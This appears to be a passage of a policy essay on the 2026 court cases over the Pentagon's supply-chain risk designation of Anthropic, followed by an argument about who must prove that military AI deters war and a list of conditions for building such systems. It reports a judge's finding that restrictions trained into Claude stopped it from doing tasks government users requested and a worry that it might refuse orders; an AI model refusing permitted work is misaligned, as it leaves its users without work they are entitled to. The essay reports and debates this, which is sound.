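Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so the case went to two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the government hadn't behaved as if it faced one. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The day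 after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and that the judges held this requires no bad motive. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented,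 arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that two days later Michael said on television that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those limits would be much wider than the two conditions described in Lin's ruling.

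The rulings also describe Anthropic's power over Claude very differently. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. One refusal the government cited involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version. The appeals court gave more weight to what Anthropic could build into a model before delivery.

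If the builder's limits exist only in writing, it may never learn that a customer has broken them. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Amodei said in June he didn't know what part Claude had played in the Minab strike. Limits trained into the model are much harder to ignore, but commanders can then reasonably fear that the model will refuse an order. The appeals ruling allows the government to exclude the supplier for that reason.

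Anthropic's conditions would also have changed little in Iran. Proposing targets for officers to approve isn't fully autonomous warfare, so Claude could have done it even if the Pentagon had accepted them. The Pentagon had other suppliers too. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026) reports that the Pentagon confirmed it had cleared Elon Musk's Grok for classified work. A company can refuse to sell, but it has little control over what a determined government does with the product.

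The Pentagon is right that private companies shouldn't set the rules of war, but that is a reason for Congress to write limits into law. It doesn't show that requiring use to be lawful is enough when the law is out of date. The dispute may also have made it harder for the United States to assure other countries that it will use military AI with restraint. Dawn reports that China's defence ministry warned in March against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. China has its own military AI and its own reasons for issuing the warning, but the implied accusation is easy to believe when a government insists on unrestricted use.

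### Who has to prove what

The people killed at Minab have names, but nobody can identify the people a prevented war would have killed, so the benefits of deterrence are easy to ignore. They are also easy to exaggerate. Suppose a targeting system will wrongly kill 1,000 people over its lifetime and might help prevent a war that would kill 500,000. It saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of that war by more than 0.2 percentage points. No study could detect such a small change, so no study could refute an advocate who claims the system has this effect or a critic who claims it raises the chance of war by the same amount.

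Whoever has to prove whether a system will prevent a war will lose the argument. No country could ever arm itself if builders had to prove that a system will prevent one. But if critics have to prove that it won't, a government may build anything as long as the war it fears is large enough.

There are good reasons to put most of the burden on the builder. Building exposes other people to danger without their consent. The armed forces and their suppliers also hold most of the evidence, and the suppliers profit from a decision to build. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, the political scientist Gary Bass reviews the usual justifications for acquiring nuclear weapons, including self-defence and the claim that they bring peace, and finds most of them badly flawed. He proposes a strict standard based on the rules for starting and fighting a just war.

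However, governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and proof of a threat may come too late to build a deterrent, as it would have if Germany had been close to a bomb in 1941.

A fairer rule is to make builders prove only what others can check. They can show how often a system misidentifies targets, whether it still works when an enemy jams it, whether it endangers a rival's nuclear forces and what its owners have used it for so far. They should not have to prove that it will prevent a war. The standard of proof should be higher when a mistake could do more damage or would be harder to undo, so it should be far higher for a superintelligence than for a sea drone.

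### Conditions a careful defender could accept

Someone who believes in deterrence could accept all of the following and still build a good deal:

1. The government names the system, the adversary and the attack it wants to prevent, and explains why the adversary would expect that attack to fail.
2. Carrying out the threat would be permissible. Sinking an invasion fleet passes, and blacking out a city's hospitals does not.
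3. The government builds enough to defeat the attack and does not pursue superiority for its own sake. It also leaves its rival able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
4. The law limits what else the system may do, and inspectors who work for neither the buyer nor the seller can check.
5. The armed forces investigate mistakes, publish what they find and count the deaths against the system when they decide whether to keep it.
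6. Permission expires. The Manhattan Project outlived the German threat that justified it, so a fresh decision should be necessary whenever the threat changes.
7. The government offers to give the system up, or to limit it, if its rival accepts the same limit and lets inspectors verify it.

A defence ministry might object that its rivals won't accept any of these conditions. That matters for the mutual limit, which requires a partner, but much less for the other six, since a country doesn't become easier to invade by investigating its own mistakes or deciding in advance what its weapons are for. Some secrecy is necessary, because an enemy could exploit a published list of targets the software fails to recognise. Inspectors with security clearances could read that list in private, as congressional committees already do with other military secrets.
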